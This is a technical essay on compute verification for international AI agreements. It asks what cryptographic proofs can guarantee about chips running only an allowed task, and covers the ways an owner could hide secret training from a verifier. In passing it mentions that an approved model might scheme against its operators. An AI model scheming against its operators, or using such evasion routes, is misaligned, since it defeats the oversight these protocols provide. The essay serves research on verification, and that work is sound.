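# Defining what compute verification should guarantee: "only the allowed task" and "nothing forbidden"

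## What does a proof of correct computation leave unsaid?

Compute verification lets the owner of a computer convince an outsider of what the machine did. The owner is called the prover, and the outsider, who does not trust the owner, is called the verifier. The practice draws on cryptography and AI policy. Cryptographers have studied since the 1980s how a weak computer can check the answers of a much stronger one. AI policy researchers took up the subject around 2023, because states that agree to limit AI development may want to check on one another.

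*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into establishing that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and within the rules, and establishing that there were no undeclared uses. Cryptographers agree on what it means to prove that an answer is correct, which gives precise definitions for much of the work on declared uses. They have no comparable agreement on what it would mean to prove that a machine did only one thing, or that it did nothing of a certain kind. Even the strongest definition of a correct answer doesn't cover how a machine spent its time, which a treaty needs to address.

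### Training and inference

The computations to be verified mostly involve neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by weighted connections, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the rule as a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i). The unit multiplies each incoming activation a_i by the weight w_ij on its connection, adds the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. Inference means running this rule from input to output with fixed weights, which happens every time a chatbot replies. Training means finding those weights by running the network on very many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Developers train a model rarely and at great expense. Baker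 and colleagues estimate that near-frontier development takes thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A single inference takes much less computation, though a popular model performs an enormous number of them.

A treaty might well allow inference and forbid training, because training produces new and possibly more capable systems, while inference uses existing models whose abilities evaluators have already had a chance to measure. The December 2025 research note *Notes on software based compute usage verification* starts from an international pause on AI development. The crudest way to enforce a pause is to switch off every AI chip and have inspectors check the power draw and cooling. But this would take away AI assistants that people value, so the note considers letting chip owners run models from an approved list, such as Llama 3.3 70B, as long as they don't secretly train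 something stronger on the same chips.

The note acknowledges that the assumptions behind this could fail. Large amounts of inference might yield training data for a more capable model, users might turn a listed model to terrorism or cyberattacks, and the model itself might be scheming against the people who run it. The note also offers an alternative that needs no cryptography, in which the chips are put in Greenland and an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. Its author doubts that the software problem is well motivated as posed, but pursues it in the hope that the tools will help solve a related problem that is.

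### Proofs from a prover who may lie

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined a proof as a conversation. The claim always has the form "x belongs to L", where x is a string that both parties hold and L is a fixed set of strings. The verifier flips coins, exchanges messages with the prover, and then accepts or rejects. The conversation has to meet two conditions:

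- Completeness: if x is in L and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than a small probability, whatever program that prover runs.

"Small" here means that for every k, the probability of error falls below 1/n^k once the input length n is large enough. Repeating the protocol can push it below 1/2^n.

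One of their examples shows how a verifier can catch a much more powerful prover in a lie. Given two numbers x and y, suppose the prover claims that y has no square root modulo x, meaning that no z satisfies z² = y (mod x). In each round the verifier picks a random z, flips a coin, and sends either z² or z²y, reduced modulo x. The prover has to say which one it received. If the claim is true, z² has a square root and z²y does not, so a powerful enough prover can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, the two kinds of message look exactly alike and the prover can only guess, so it passes all n rounds with probability 1/2^n.

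The verifier never inspects the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier does not need to know the prover's program, and that trusting its own coin tosses is enough. This is the definition's main attraction for most purposes, but it should worry anyone who wants to use it for compute verification, because a condition that covers every possible prover also covers provers that do much more than answer.

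Most practical protocols are arguments, which have a weaker form of soundness. A convincing argument for a false statement may exist, but finding it would require an infeasible computation, such as breaking a cryptosystem (Thaler 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum 2026) proved that very efficient arguments about computations with limited memory need to assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Earlier protocols of comparable efficiency needed a stronger assumption. These arguments still prove the same claim as in 1989, that x is in L.

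### Verifiable computation

Verifiable computation applies these techniques to programs. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, by Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno, introduced the term in 2009 for a setting in which a weak client gives a function to untrusted workers to compute. Checking the result must take the client far less work than computing it from scratch.

Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, describe how most systems prove that a program outputs y on input x. Prover and verifier first turn the program into a circuit of simple logic gates. The prover runs the circuit on x and keeps a transcript of the value on every wire. A transcript is valid if the input wires carry x, every gate worked correctly, and the output wires carry y. A valid transcript exists only if y is correct, so the prover only has to show that one exists. Reading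 the whole transcript would be as much work for the verifier as running the program, so the prover encodes it with enough redundancy that a few random checks will expose a mistake.

Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, state the guarantee as a game. A cheating worker chooses a function f and a series of inputs, and wins if the client ever accepts a wrong output. For a single input x and an error bound ε, the guarantee comes to this:

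- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier accepts and obtains y = f(x), with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every computationally feasible prover, Pr[the verifier accepts some y ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

In their simplest scheme, the client picks a random input r and computes f(r) itself ahead of time. Later it sends the worker both r and the real input x, in random order, and accepts the answer for x only if the answer for r is right. To cheat, the worker has to get r right and x wrong without knowing which is which, so it succeeds at most half the time. This works when x is also random. For other inputs, the client encrypts both so that they look alike. If the client sends many encrypted copies instead of two inputs, the chance of successful cheating falls exponentially.

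The client's losing condition depends only on y, f and x, so a worker who returns f(x) and then runs some other job has not cheated. The worker doesn't even have to compute f when asked, because a result saved from last week or obtained from someone else's machine also gives the right y.

Informal descriptions of the field tend to blur the difference between checking an output and checking what the machine did. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem as checking that the prover obtained the output through the specified computation, which sounds like a check on the machine's past activity. But the guarantee it then states is that the verifier accepts when y = f(x) and almost always rejects otherwise. Walfish and Blumberg describe their approach as specifying correct behaviour and making any departure from it visible. The behaviour they specify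 is producing y, so the approach reveals a wrong y but not a secret training run, even though their description, read literally, would cover both.

### Commitments and zero knowledge

Two further tools turn up in nearly every proposal for checking AI chips, and it is easy to expect too much of both.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A prover who hands over the hash of a file has committed to it. The verifier learns next to nothing about the contents, and the prover cannot later substitute a different file. In a hash tree, the prover hashes the pieces of a large record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. The prover can later reveal one piece without revealing the rest. Anchuri and colleagues have the prover commit in this way to all the activations of an inference, then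 reveal a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network cables of a data centre record its traffic. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the recordings, and the prover stores the originals in case of a later challenge. A commitment fixes the contents of a record but does not show that the record is complete. In this design, the assurance of completeness comes from where the devices are placed on the cables.

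Zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns. Goldwasser and colleagues call a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the claim is true, could itself have produced everything it sees in the exchange in reasonable time. Their square-root protocol does not meet this definition until they repair it later in the paper. In the first version, the prover's answers tell an honest verifier nothing new, because it already knows its own coin flips, but a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 in place of a proper challenge and learn whether 42 has a square root modulo x, which it may have had no way of computing.

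The zero-knowledge property matters for treaties because no AI company or state wants to hand its weights to a rival's inspectors. But it protects the prover and doesn't limit what the prover computes or learns. If anything, a perfect zero-knowledge proof makes other work easier to hide than an ordinary proof does, because the verifier learns only that the proven statement is true and gets no incidental clues.

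### Two machines with the same proof

Suppose a cluster of chips is available for 100 hours. The allowed task is to run a listed model on a fixed batch of prompts x, which takes 40 hours, including the time to generate the proof. (Generating a proof takes significant time for large models. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single inference on a model with up to 13 billion parameters.) One owner runs the task and leaves the cluster idle for the other 60 hours. Another owner, with an identical cluster, runs the task and spends the other 60 hours training a secret model.

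Both owners send the verifier an output y and a proof. Each proof is computed from the program, the input, the activations and some random coins, and does not depend on the secret training. If the two owners happen to use the same coins, their proofs are identical, and otherwise the proofs come from the same probability distribution. By completeness, the verifier must accept the idle owner, so it must accept the busy owner with exactly the same probability. Soundness does not help, because it only limits the acceptance of incorrect outputs, and both outputs are correct.

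Requiring the proof within 40 hours doesn't stop the owner from doing the allowed task first and training the secret model afterwards. A larger allowed task would help. If K is the total work the cluster can do in the period, c is the least work that could have produced the proof by any method, and u is all other work, then u ≤ K − c. In the example, this leaves up to 60 hours for anything else. Limiting that to 5 hours would require an allowed task that takes at least 95.

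Baker and colleagues call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting, and both of its inputs come from outside the proof. The verifier gets K by inspecting the hardware, and c from a belief about the fastest known method. If the owner has privately found a way to do the allowed task in 25 hours, the owner has 75 hours for other work, but the verifier still calculates 60. The accounting also assumes that the owner did the task on that cluster during those 100 hours, which a proof of correctness does not establish.

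### Three guarantees

To keep these distinctions clear, let H be the set of computations that one machine actually carried out in a given period. Let C be the allowed task, which computes f. Let A be the set of computations that the rules count as part of doing C, and let F be the set of forbidden computations.

- The correctness guarantee: y = f(x). In terms of runs, there is a run of C that begins with x and ends with y.
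- The only-allowed guarantee: C is in H, and every computation in H belongs to A.
- The nothing-forbidden guarantee: no computation in H belongs to F.

The correctness guarantee claims that something exists, and recent work on AI keeps that form. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about the training of language models, defines the provable statements as {x | ∃w : (x, w) ∈ R}. Here x is the public statement, R is the relation that defines valid training, and w is a witness consisting of the model's weights and activations. The definition requires only that w exist in the mathematical sense, without reference to a time or place. Many systems also prove that the prover knows the witness, and Thaler gives an example of why that matters. For some hash functions, every string is the hash of something, so proving that a matching password exists would prove nothing about who has it. Knowledge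 of the activations does suggest that C was run somewhere, at some time, but that is still a claim about one run, while the only-allowed and nothing-forbidden guarantees are about all of H.

The table below tests the three guarantees against some possible histories. The forbidden class F is any training that produces a model above some capability limit.

| What the machine did | Correctness | Only-allowed | Nothing-forbidden |
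|---|---|---|---|
| Ran C, reported y, stood idle | holds | holds | holds |
| Ran C, reported y, simulated the weather | holds | fails | holds |
| Ran C, reported y, trained a secret model above the limit | holds | fails | fails |
| Ran only C, but the owner reported a false output | fails | holds | holds |
| Ran nothing, and the owner reported a y from elsewhere | holds | fails | holds |
| Ran only C, an approved fine-tuning job that took a model over the limit | holds | holds | fails |

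Neither guarantee implies the other. The machine that ran the weather simulation did nothing forbidden, but it did work other than the allowed task. In the fine-tuning job, which is further training of an existing model, the owner did exactly what the permit described, but that work turned out to be forbidden.

Extra assumptions can connect the two guarantees. If no computation is in both A and F, the only-allowed guarantee implies the nothing-forbidden one. Whoever drafts the rules has to ensure this, which may be difficult. For example, if the allowed task is a cloud service that runs whatever code its customers send, a customer can send a training script, and the machine that runs it is still doing only the allowed task. In the other direction, if F contains everything outside A, and the machine did run C, then the nothing-forbidden guarantee implies the only-allowed one. But this also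 bans every harmless computation that nobody thought to list in A. The December 2025 note tried a similar formal definition and found it too restrictive.

Baker and colleagues start from D, the set of computations that the owner declares. If everything in H is in D, and nothing in D is in F, then nothing in H is in F. The inference is valid, but much of the support for its premises has to come from outside the cryptography. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the first premise, that everything in H is in D, for a cluster whose location the verifier already knows. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the owner later has to show that the declared workloads account for it. The method assumes that undeclared work inside the cluster would disturb the traffic. The paper expressly leaves it to others to determine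 whether the declared workloads break any rule and whether the owner has other chips elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists "negative claims", that certain operations did not take place, among those that a proposed tamper-proof monitoring processor could support, though this support also depends on compute accounting.

An owner with more than one place to hide work can also exceed the overall limit without failing any check. Suppose the rules forbid 100 units of secret training, and the checks on known clusters and the search for unknown ones can each miss 60. The owner could then do 120 units undetected. Baker and colleagues notice this problem and suggest tightening the individual thresholds, for instance to half the overall limit.

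The difficulty of proving a negative does not fully explain this limit, since the square-root protocol proves convincingly that no z exists. That protocol works because two numbers that both parties hold determine whether z exists, and because a prover who is wrong cannot answer the challenges. But no string the verifier holds contains a machine's history, and an owner who has secretly trained a model can still answer every question about x, y and f that an innocent owner can. To tell the two owners apart, the verifier has to look for something the secret work uses up or gives off, such as the memory it fills or the power it draws.

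## Why is "it computed nothing else" too strict a definition?

The December 2025 note on software-based verification is about whether chip owners can prove that they are "not doing very much besides a particular allowed computation". Its author tried once to define this mathematically, using the fact that secret work uses up memory, but found the definition "a bit too restrictive" and could not come up with anything better. The author developed the ideas with Nathan Sheffield, an expert on computing in borrowed memory, but Sheffield did not check the text, and the author thinks it fairly likely that the note contains major errors.

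### The definition

The prover has a fixed period to run the allowed task C on an input x. An ordinary run would give the verifier little to check, so the prover runs a modified task C′ that also depends on random bits from the verifier. The two exchange messages, and at the end the verifier decides whether to report the prover for breaking the treaty. The author calls this a memory exhaustion protocol because it is meant to keep the prover's memory so full that little other work fits.

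Security is relative to a class of computational problems, L, which has nothing to do with the set L in the 1989 definition of a proof. A protocol is L-secure if the following holds for every problem C\* that is outside L and is not C, and for every prover that computes C\* at any point during the protocol:

Pr[the verifier reports the prover] ≥ 0.99

A protocol is L-great if it meets three conditions:

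- It is L-secure.
- The verifier never reports an honest prover.
- For an honest prover, C′ needs at most twice the time and memory of C, plus a fixed start-up cost.

The main attraction of this definition is that "every problem" includes problems nobody has thought of yet. The treaty's drafters would not need to list training algorithms, and the ban would already cover a method invented next year.

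The condition applies to "every prover", with no limit on the prover's computing power. But the note's protocols rely on unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute, including the security of hash functions, so in practice the condition can only cover provers who can't break those assumptions.

"At any point" means that one second of prohibited work counts as much as a month of it. Under the informal version, the owner only had to avoid doing very much else. The formal version allows extra work if it is of an easy kind, but has no exception for work that is brief.

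The 99% is a probability over the random choices made during the protocol. An owner who breaks the rules in one period may have a 1% chance of escaping detection. If the checks in different periods are independent, an owner who trains secretly through ten periods has at most a 10⁻²⁰ chance of escaping every check. An honest owner is guaranteed never to be accused. This matters in practice because daily checks with a 1% false alarm rate would lead to three or four false accusations a year.

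The third condition keeps the protocol practical to run. But if C′ actually uses twice the memory, a model that fills more than half of the owner's memory no longer fits.

None of the three conditions requires the owner to run C, and an owner who leaves the machine idle has computed nothing outside L. So despite its wording, L-security guarantees only that nothing forbidden was computed, where "forbidden" means everything outside L except C. A protocol that must also show that the allowed task was run needs a separate check on the output.

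### What the class L is for

L is the class of work that the verifier agrees to overlook. L cannot be empty, since any machine that is switched on keeps a clock, moves data and answers messages. A larger L makes security easier to achieve but less valuable. If L contained every problem, a verifier that never reported anyone would satisfy all three conditions.

For the simplest case, in which the owner has promised to compute nothing, the author chooses L to be Y_ε, the class of problems that a program can solve with a read-only input of size N, εN of free working memory and (1 − ε)N of catalytic space. *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (Koucký, Pyne and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalytic machine as one with a second, much larger memory that is already full, which the program may overwrite as long as it restores the original contents.

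This matches what an owner can do after a verifier has filled 99% of the memory with random data that the owner must return at the end. Any other work has to fit in the remaining 1%, or use the filled part temporarily and then restore its contents. The author expects the borrowed space to be of little use.

On an H100, a common AI chip with roughly 100 GB of fast memory, ε = 0.01 leaves 1 GB free. That is very little for training a language model, but across a thousand H100s it equals the full memory of ten. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. This comparison overstates the danger, because ten whole chips are much more useful than 1 GB on each of a thousand chips. But Y_ε has no time limit,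 so a small job could run for the entire period. The author concedes that the class should probably take time into account.

### A network with two layers

The author's complaint about the definition concerns an owner who runs Llama and learns the activations of a middle layer along the way. This seems harmless, yet the definition treats it as a violation. The note leaves the point there and contains no proof, but a network with two layers is enough to derive the conflict:

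h = relu(W₁x)

y = W₂h

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x is a pair of numbers, W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₂ is (1, 1). For x = (3, 1), the first layer gives (2, −2), which relu turns into h = (2, 0), and the output is y = 2. For x = (1, 3), h is (0, 2) and y is again 2. The network outputs the absolute difference between the two numbers. Finding h from x is a different problem from finding y from x, because h also shows which number is larger and y does not.

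Now take a much larger network of the same form, and suppose that computing h lies outside L.

1. An honest prover who runs the network layer by layer computes h on the way to y.
2. Computing h is not the allowed task C, and by assumption it is not in L.
3. If the protocol is L-secure, the verifier reports this prover with probability at least 99%.
4. If the verifier never reports an honest prover, it reports this one with probability 0.

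The two cannot both be true, so no protocol is L-great for a prover who works through the layers openly. Allowing some false alarms would not help, because the verifier would have to raise one on at least 99% of honest runs.

The author proposes solving this with obfuscation, which means rewriting the program so that the owner can run it and obtain y without learning h. The author's sketch of a protocol for arbitrary tasks uses this method. But it conflicts with the third condition, because the author expects the necessary cryptography to add an enormous overhead and the definition allows only a factor of two.

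The conflict depends on h being outside L, and for Y_ε that depends on how one counts the weights. Multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers takes almost no working memory, because a program can compute one entry at a time with a running total. If the weights sit on the read-only input, which doesn't count toward working memory, then h is in L and the conflict disappears. But running an unlisted model would also take little working memory as long as its weights fit on that input, so the definition would let the owner run models that the treaty was supposed to exclude.

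If the weights count against the free memory instead, even one layer of Llama 3.3 70B is too big, because it takes about 1.7 GB at two bytes per weight and only 1 GB is free. The unlisted model is then presumably outside L, but so is the first step of an honest run. Neither way of counting puts the boundary in the right place for a treaty.

### The same answer in another form

Adding h to the list of exemptions is not enough to fix the definition, because it would still prohibit trivial variants of the output. The problem is the word "computes", which the note does not define. Two natural readings of the word both cause problems, though the note discusses neither.

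On one reading, an owner has computed anything they could now write down with almost no further effort. An honest owner who holds y has then also computed every string that can be made by flipping one or more of y's bits. If y has n bits, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such variants, and each is a different function of x from the one the owner is allowed to compute. If C is outside L, the variants are outside it too, for any reasonable L, because an easy way to compute a variant would give an easy way to compute y by flipping the bits back. The verifier would then have to report every honest owner for solving 2ⁿ − 1 prohibited problems.

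On the other reading, an owner has computed something only if it appeared in memory. An owner who does nothing further with y is now safe. But compressing the reply, encrypting it for a customer or hashing it for the company's records produces a new function of x, and if that function is outside L, the verifier must report the owner. This reading also stops owners from using obfuscation to get around the definition. An obfuscated run keeps a scrambled version of h in memory, which is itself a function of x that differs from y. Someone with the unscrambling key could easily turn it back into h, so if computing h is outside L, computing the scrambled version generally is too.

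Exempting everything that the prescribed program C′ writes to memory would allow both the obfuscated run and the ordinary one. But engineers constantly reorder a model's arithmetic to make it run faster, and each new ordering leaves different partial sums in memory. An owner who found a faster way to run the approved model on the approved prompts would be in violation unless the verifier had approved that version of the software in advance.

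A better definition would have to count only what the owner has learned or produced beyond what they can easily get from x and y. Cryptographers already define knowledge in this way, so their definitions are a natural starting point. Another approach is to look at the structure of a workload instead of listing problems. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property that inference workloads naturally have and that, it argues, frontier training cannot have.

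The author calls finding a better property "pretty important" and lists it second among the directions for future work. The first, more basic direction is to list concrete properties that would be worth verifying. The author would like each to be at least as crisp as the statement that not much memory-intensive work is happening besides inference on a named Llama model. That informal statement is in some ways better than the formal definition, because it tolerates small amounts of extra work and nobody would think it prohibits flipping the bits of a reply.

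### When the allowed task does the harm

The definition is also too weak, because an owner who runs only C satisfies it whatever C is for. It also allows undeclared prompts, because C has to be the whole function that the approved model computes, and an owner who feeds the model undeclared prompts is still computing C. C can't be a single question, because classes such as L contain functions, which have an answer for every possible input. Classifying a single question this way isn't useful, since a program can store the answer and print it without working it out.

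This is why the note needs to assume that unlimited inference on the approved model is harmless. Taken literally, that assumption cannot be right, because inference can carry out any computation. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves this for an openly available model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. The proof uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that reads the symbols at the front of a string, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols at the end, and deletes from the front. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can run any program, and the paper gives a prompt that makes the model apply every one of those rules correctly, with sampling set so that the same input always gives the same output. Repeating this with a window that slides along the growing string turns the model into a general-purpose computer. In principle,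 then, an owner could carry out a secret training run using only inference on an approved model.

In practice, this would be too slow for any owner to train a competitive model this way. The model uses about 17 billion weights for each token, the small unit of text that it reads and writes, so looking up part of one rule takes roughly 34 billion arithmetic operations. The result matters more for drafting the rules, because "inference on an approved model" and "training" are not separate classes of computation unless the rules also limit the inputs or the amount of work. Approving a less capable model would not separate them either, because Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result for untrained networks with random weights, provided that the networks were above a certain size and another program translated the symbols.

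The note raises a more realistic worry, which is that the approved model writes training data for another model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text in eight languages, grown from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it, with up to 13 billion parameters, were competitive with open models of similar size. This does not show that a generator can produce a model better than itself, and the paper warns that errors can enter the data and that repeated training on generated text can make a model's output less diverse.

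*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives more reason for concern. In one experiment, a model improved by 16.6% after training on 840 million tokens of rephrased text that it had generated itself. Stronger models gained more from such text than weaker ones, and the text seemed to help even when the generator was no better than the model being trained. A very weak generator, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, did not produce useful data. But Llama 3.3 70B is seventy times that size, so its inclusion on the approved list can't be justified by assuming it is too weak to help. The experiments were small, however, and the owner would still need to do the training elsewhere. How much harm the data could do depends on how many chips the verifier can't monitor.

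Reinforcement learning divides the work in a similar way. A model answers many prompts, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it takes much of the time. *Seer* (2025) reports that it took 63–87% of the time in three production workloads. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% on ordinary prompts and 58% with longer reasoning, for a model with 32 billion parameters. An owner who could pass off this part as permitted inference would have to hide only the rest of the training.

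The definition gives some protection here if C specifies the exact weights. Each adjustment changes the weights, so after the first round the answers no longer come from the approved model. But the owner could still collect many answers from the unchanged model, keep the best, and train on them elsewhere.

The approved model might also be used for banned research. Scher considers a treaty that bans some AI research as well as large training runs, and expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any such treaty takes effect. If an approved model can do the banned research, the verifier has to know what people use it for, which requires running classifiers on prompts, tool use and replies. Users could disguise their requests, and the owner would have to prove to outsiders that the classifiers were run on everything.

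The alternative is to list only models that cannot do such research. But Scher notes that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that the methods for removing an ability or training a model to refuse are not robust. An L-great protocol would therefore be no more reliable than the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

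## How can cryptography say what a machine has or has not worked out?

L-security fails because the December 2025 note never defines "computes". Cryptographers had a similar problem with "knows", a word they need whenever a proof that a secret exists is not enough. They solved it by saying that a machine knows something if an outsider with access to the machine could extract it.

### Extraction

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, made this precise after arguing that the definitions then in common use were inadequate. They start from a relation R that pairs each problem x with its solutions, which they call witnesses. A prover talks to the verifier about x, and the verifier accepts with probability p(x). The knowledge error κ(x) is roughly the chance that the verifier accepts a prover who knows no witness. The protocol is a proof of knowledge if a single program,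 the knowledge extractor, can print a witness whenever p(x) > κ(x), in an expected number of steps of at most

|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x))

where |x| is the length of x and c is a constant.

The extractor uses the prover as a black box. It can supply any beginning of a conversation, receive the prover's next message, and go back and try a different continuation. A verifier in a live conversation can't go back, so an extractor may extract a secret from the prover even when the verifier learns nothing about it.

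One of their examples involves two graphs, G₁ and G₂, which are networks of dots and lines. The graphs are identical except for the labels on the dots, and the prover claims to know a relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover scrambles the labels of G₁ and sends the result, H. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, and the prover has to show how to relabel it to get H. A prover who doesn't know the relabelling can prepare H for only one of the two choices, so the knowledge error is 1/2. The extractor obtains H, asks how to relabel G₁, rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent H, and asks how to relabel G₂. Combining the two answers gives a relabelling that turns G₁ into G₂. Repeating the protocol 20 times in a row reduces the knowledge error to about one in a million.

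The formula also covers unreliable provers. If κ is zero, the extractor may take a hundred times as long with a prover who succeeds 1% of the time as with one who always succeeds. The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power.

But it covers only knowledge that the prover chooses to show. Bellare and Goldreich withhold the prover's private inputs and coin tosses from the extractor because they want to capture the knowledge "demonstrated by the interaction". That makes sense for someone logging in to a computer, who wants to demonstrate what they know. But the owner of a secret model wants to hide it, so an extractor for compute verification needs access to the machine's whole memory.

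### Short programs and time limits

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity offers a way to adapt the definition. K^t(z | w) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string z within t steps when it has w to read. Let x now be everything the machine started with or received, including weights, prompts, data and random numbers. Let y be the allowed output, s the full contents of the memory at some moment, and z = C\*(x) the result of some other computation. The machine has worked out z if, at any moment in the period,

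K^t(z | x, y, s) ≤ a and K^t(z | x, y) ≥ b

where b is much larger than a. In words, a short and fast program can get z from the machine's memory, but no program of similar length can get it that quickly from the inputs and the allowed output.

This allows the trivial variants of y that L-security prohibited. A short, fast program can flip the bits of the reply y, compress it or hash it, so K^t(z | x, y) is small and the owner has worked out nothing new. The same is true of encrypting the reply, because the key is one of the machine's inputs.

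Without the time limit, "run C\* on x" would be a short program for z, and nothing would ever count as worked out. With it, that program helps only if C\* finishes within t steps, so the choice of t determines how much extra work the verifier ignores. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, at the usual estimate of six per weight per token. If t is 10¹⁸, a program can recompute a middle layer's activations for any ordinary prompt within the limit, so they don't count as worked out. The trained weights do count, assuming that nobody knows a vastly faster way to find them. Splitting training into many small steps doesn't help the owner, because each result is compared with x, not with the previous step.

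Honest work can also exceed this limit. Suppose an owner serves a billion tokens and saves all the activations. Reproducing them takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which puts the owner over the limit. To allow this, the verifier would have to raise t more than a hundredfold, which would also allow secret training of that size.

The definition also excludes every result shorter than b bits, since a program can contain the result itself. If b is 1,000, a banned experiment that occupies the cluster for a month but produces only a yes or no doesn't count.

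Under this definition, it is also much harder to show that a machine does not hold z than to show that it does. If z would take a lot of computation to get from x alone, the verifier can show that the machine holds z by finding one program that recovers it from the machine's memory. Showing that the machine does not hold z requires ruling out every program of up to a bits. With a = 200, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁰ such programs, and the verifier would have to repeat the exercise for every forbidden z. Mathematicians have no general method for proving such lower bounds for a task like training.

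Questioning the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because an owner who knows z can run the program of an owner who doesn't and send the same messages. Only a shortage of resources such as memory or time can prevent this.

### Proofs of ignorance

In one setting, a prover can show that she lacks knowledge. *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding* (Deshpande and Kalai, 2018) defines a proof system in which the prover generates a problem x herself, together with a proof that she doesn't know a witness for it. The paper constructs such proofs for problems that are hard on average and random self-reducible, meaning that anyone who could solve random instances could solve every instance. The proof needs no interaction if both parties share a common reference string, a public string that the prover did not choose.

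A toy example, simpler than the general setting, shows how this can work. In some number systems, raising g to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is infeasible. The public string contains c = g^a, and nobody knows a. The prover picks a random u and publishes u and x = c·g^u, which equals g^(a+u). If she knew the power that gives x, she could subtract u and find a. Since finding a is infeasible, she doesn't know the power.

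The argument depends on a problem that nobody can solve, but a treaty covers problems that the owner can solve and has promised not to. A cluster that can train a frontier model in a few months gives its owner a feasible way to obtain the forbidden weights, so the verifier can't base a proof of ignorance on the infeasibility of obtaining them. The prover also chooses x so that she can prove her ignorance, while a treaty verifier needs to ask about models that the owner may have been training for months. Finally, the proof covers only one witness for one problem, so an owner could publish a valid proof of ignorance about x and use the rest of the machine for training.

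Deshpande and Kalai built the proofs for another purpose, a two-message protocol that hides a witness from the verifier. Jakobsson and Yung's *Proving Without Knowing* (1996) introduced an earlier, related kind of proof, in which the prover doesn't need to know whether the statement is true, and "agnostic" proofs, in which the prover cannot find out by taking part. Agnostic proofs have a similar limit, because they restrict only what the prover learns from the protocol's messages, and an owner of ten thousand chips might still find out in some other way.

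### An ideal owner with a budget

The trouble with t was that it had to cover both the by-products of honest work and the extra work that the verifier was prepared to overlook. A definition based on simulation can separate the two. Simulation is the idea behind zero knowledge, in which the verifier could have produced the conversation on its own. The version below adapts this idea to the prover by comparing the real owner with an ideal owner who clearly could not have done much other work.

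- In the real case, an owner P goes through the protocol. If the verifier accepts, record everything P holds at the end and everything P has sent to others. If the verifier rejects, record a blank.
- In the ideal case, an ideal owner S receives the allowed output y and a stated leakage ℓ(x), and may perform at most r operations of its own. S then produces a record.

The protocol meets the definition if no feasible test T, even one that knows x, can tell the two records apart:

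|Pr[T(real) = 1] − Pr[T(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

A single S must work for every feasible P. S may read P's program, including any private data that P starts with, but the work of running that program counts against r. If S could be chosen separately for each P, the definition would be empty. For an owner who trains one particular secret model, there would always be an ideal owner whose program already contained the finished weights and could print them with almost no work. Bellare and Goldreich likewise require a single extractor for all provers.

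The answer now depends on the leakage. Suppose customers send (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal probability to the small two-layer network from before. Both inputs give the same output y but different values for the middle layer h, and an owner who runs the network openly holds h.

If the leakage is empty, S receives only y = 2, so it produces the right h at most half the time, whatever it does. A test given x can compute h and compare. The real record passes every time and the ideal record at most half the time, so the gap is at least 1/2. Increasing r would not close this gap, because S lacks information, not computing power. Under this version, the owner is not allowed to learn even the customer's prompt, and could comply only by running the model in some disguised form.

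If S also receives x, it can compute h itself, and that computation counts against r. This takes almost no compute for two numbers, but for a billion tokens it again exceeds any sensible budget.

If the leakage is the full trace, meaning the input and every activation, S copies h into its record. S then doesn't have to compute the activations, even for a billion tokens, so r can stay at 10¹⁸ operations however much inference the owner performs. Partial sums are not in the trace, but S can recreate them for any ordinary prompt within r, so engineers could reorder the model's arithmetic without asking permission. No known method would let S produce the secretly trained weights from the trace with 10¹⁸ operations.

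This version also detects the month-long experiment with a yes-or-no result. If r is too small to run the experiment and nobody can predict the outcome, S has to guess. When a test repeats the experiment to check the records, the real record will always be right, while the ideal one will be right only about half the time.

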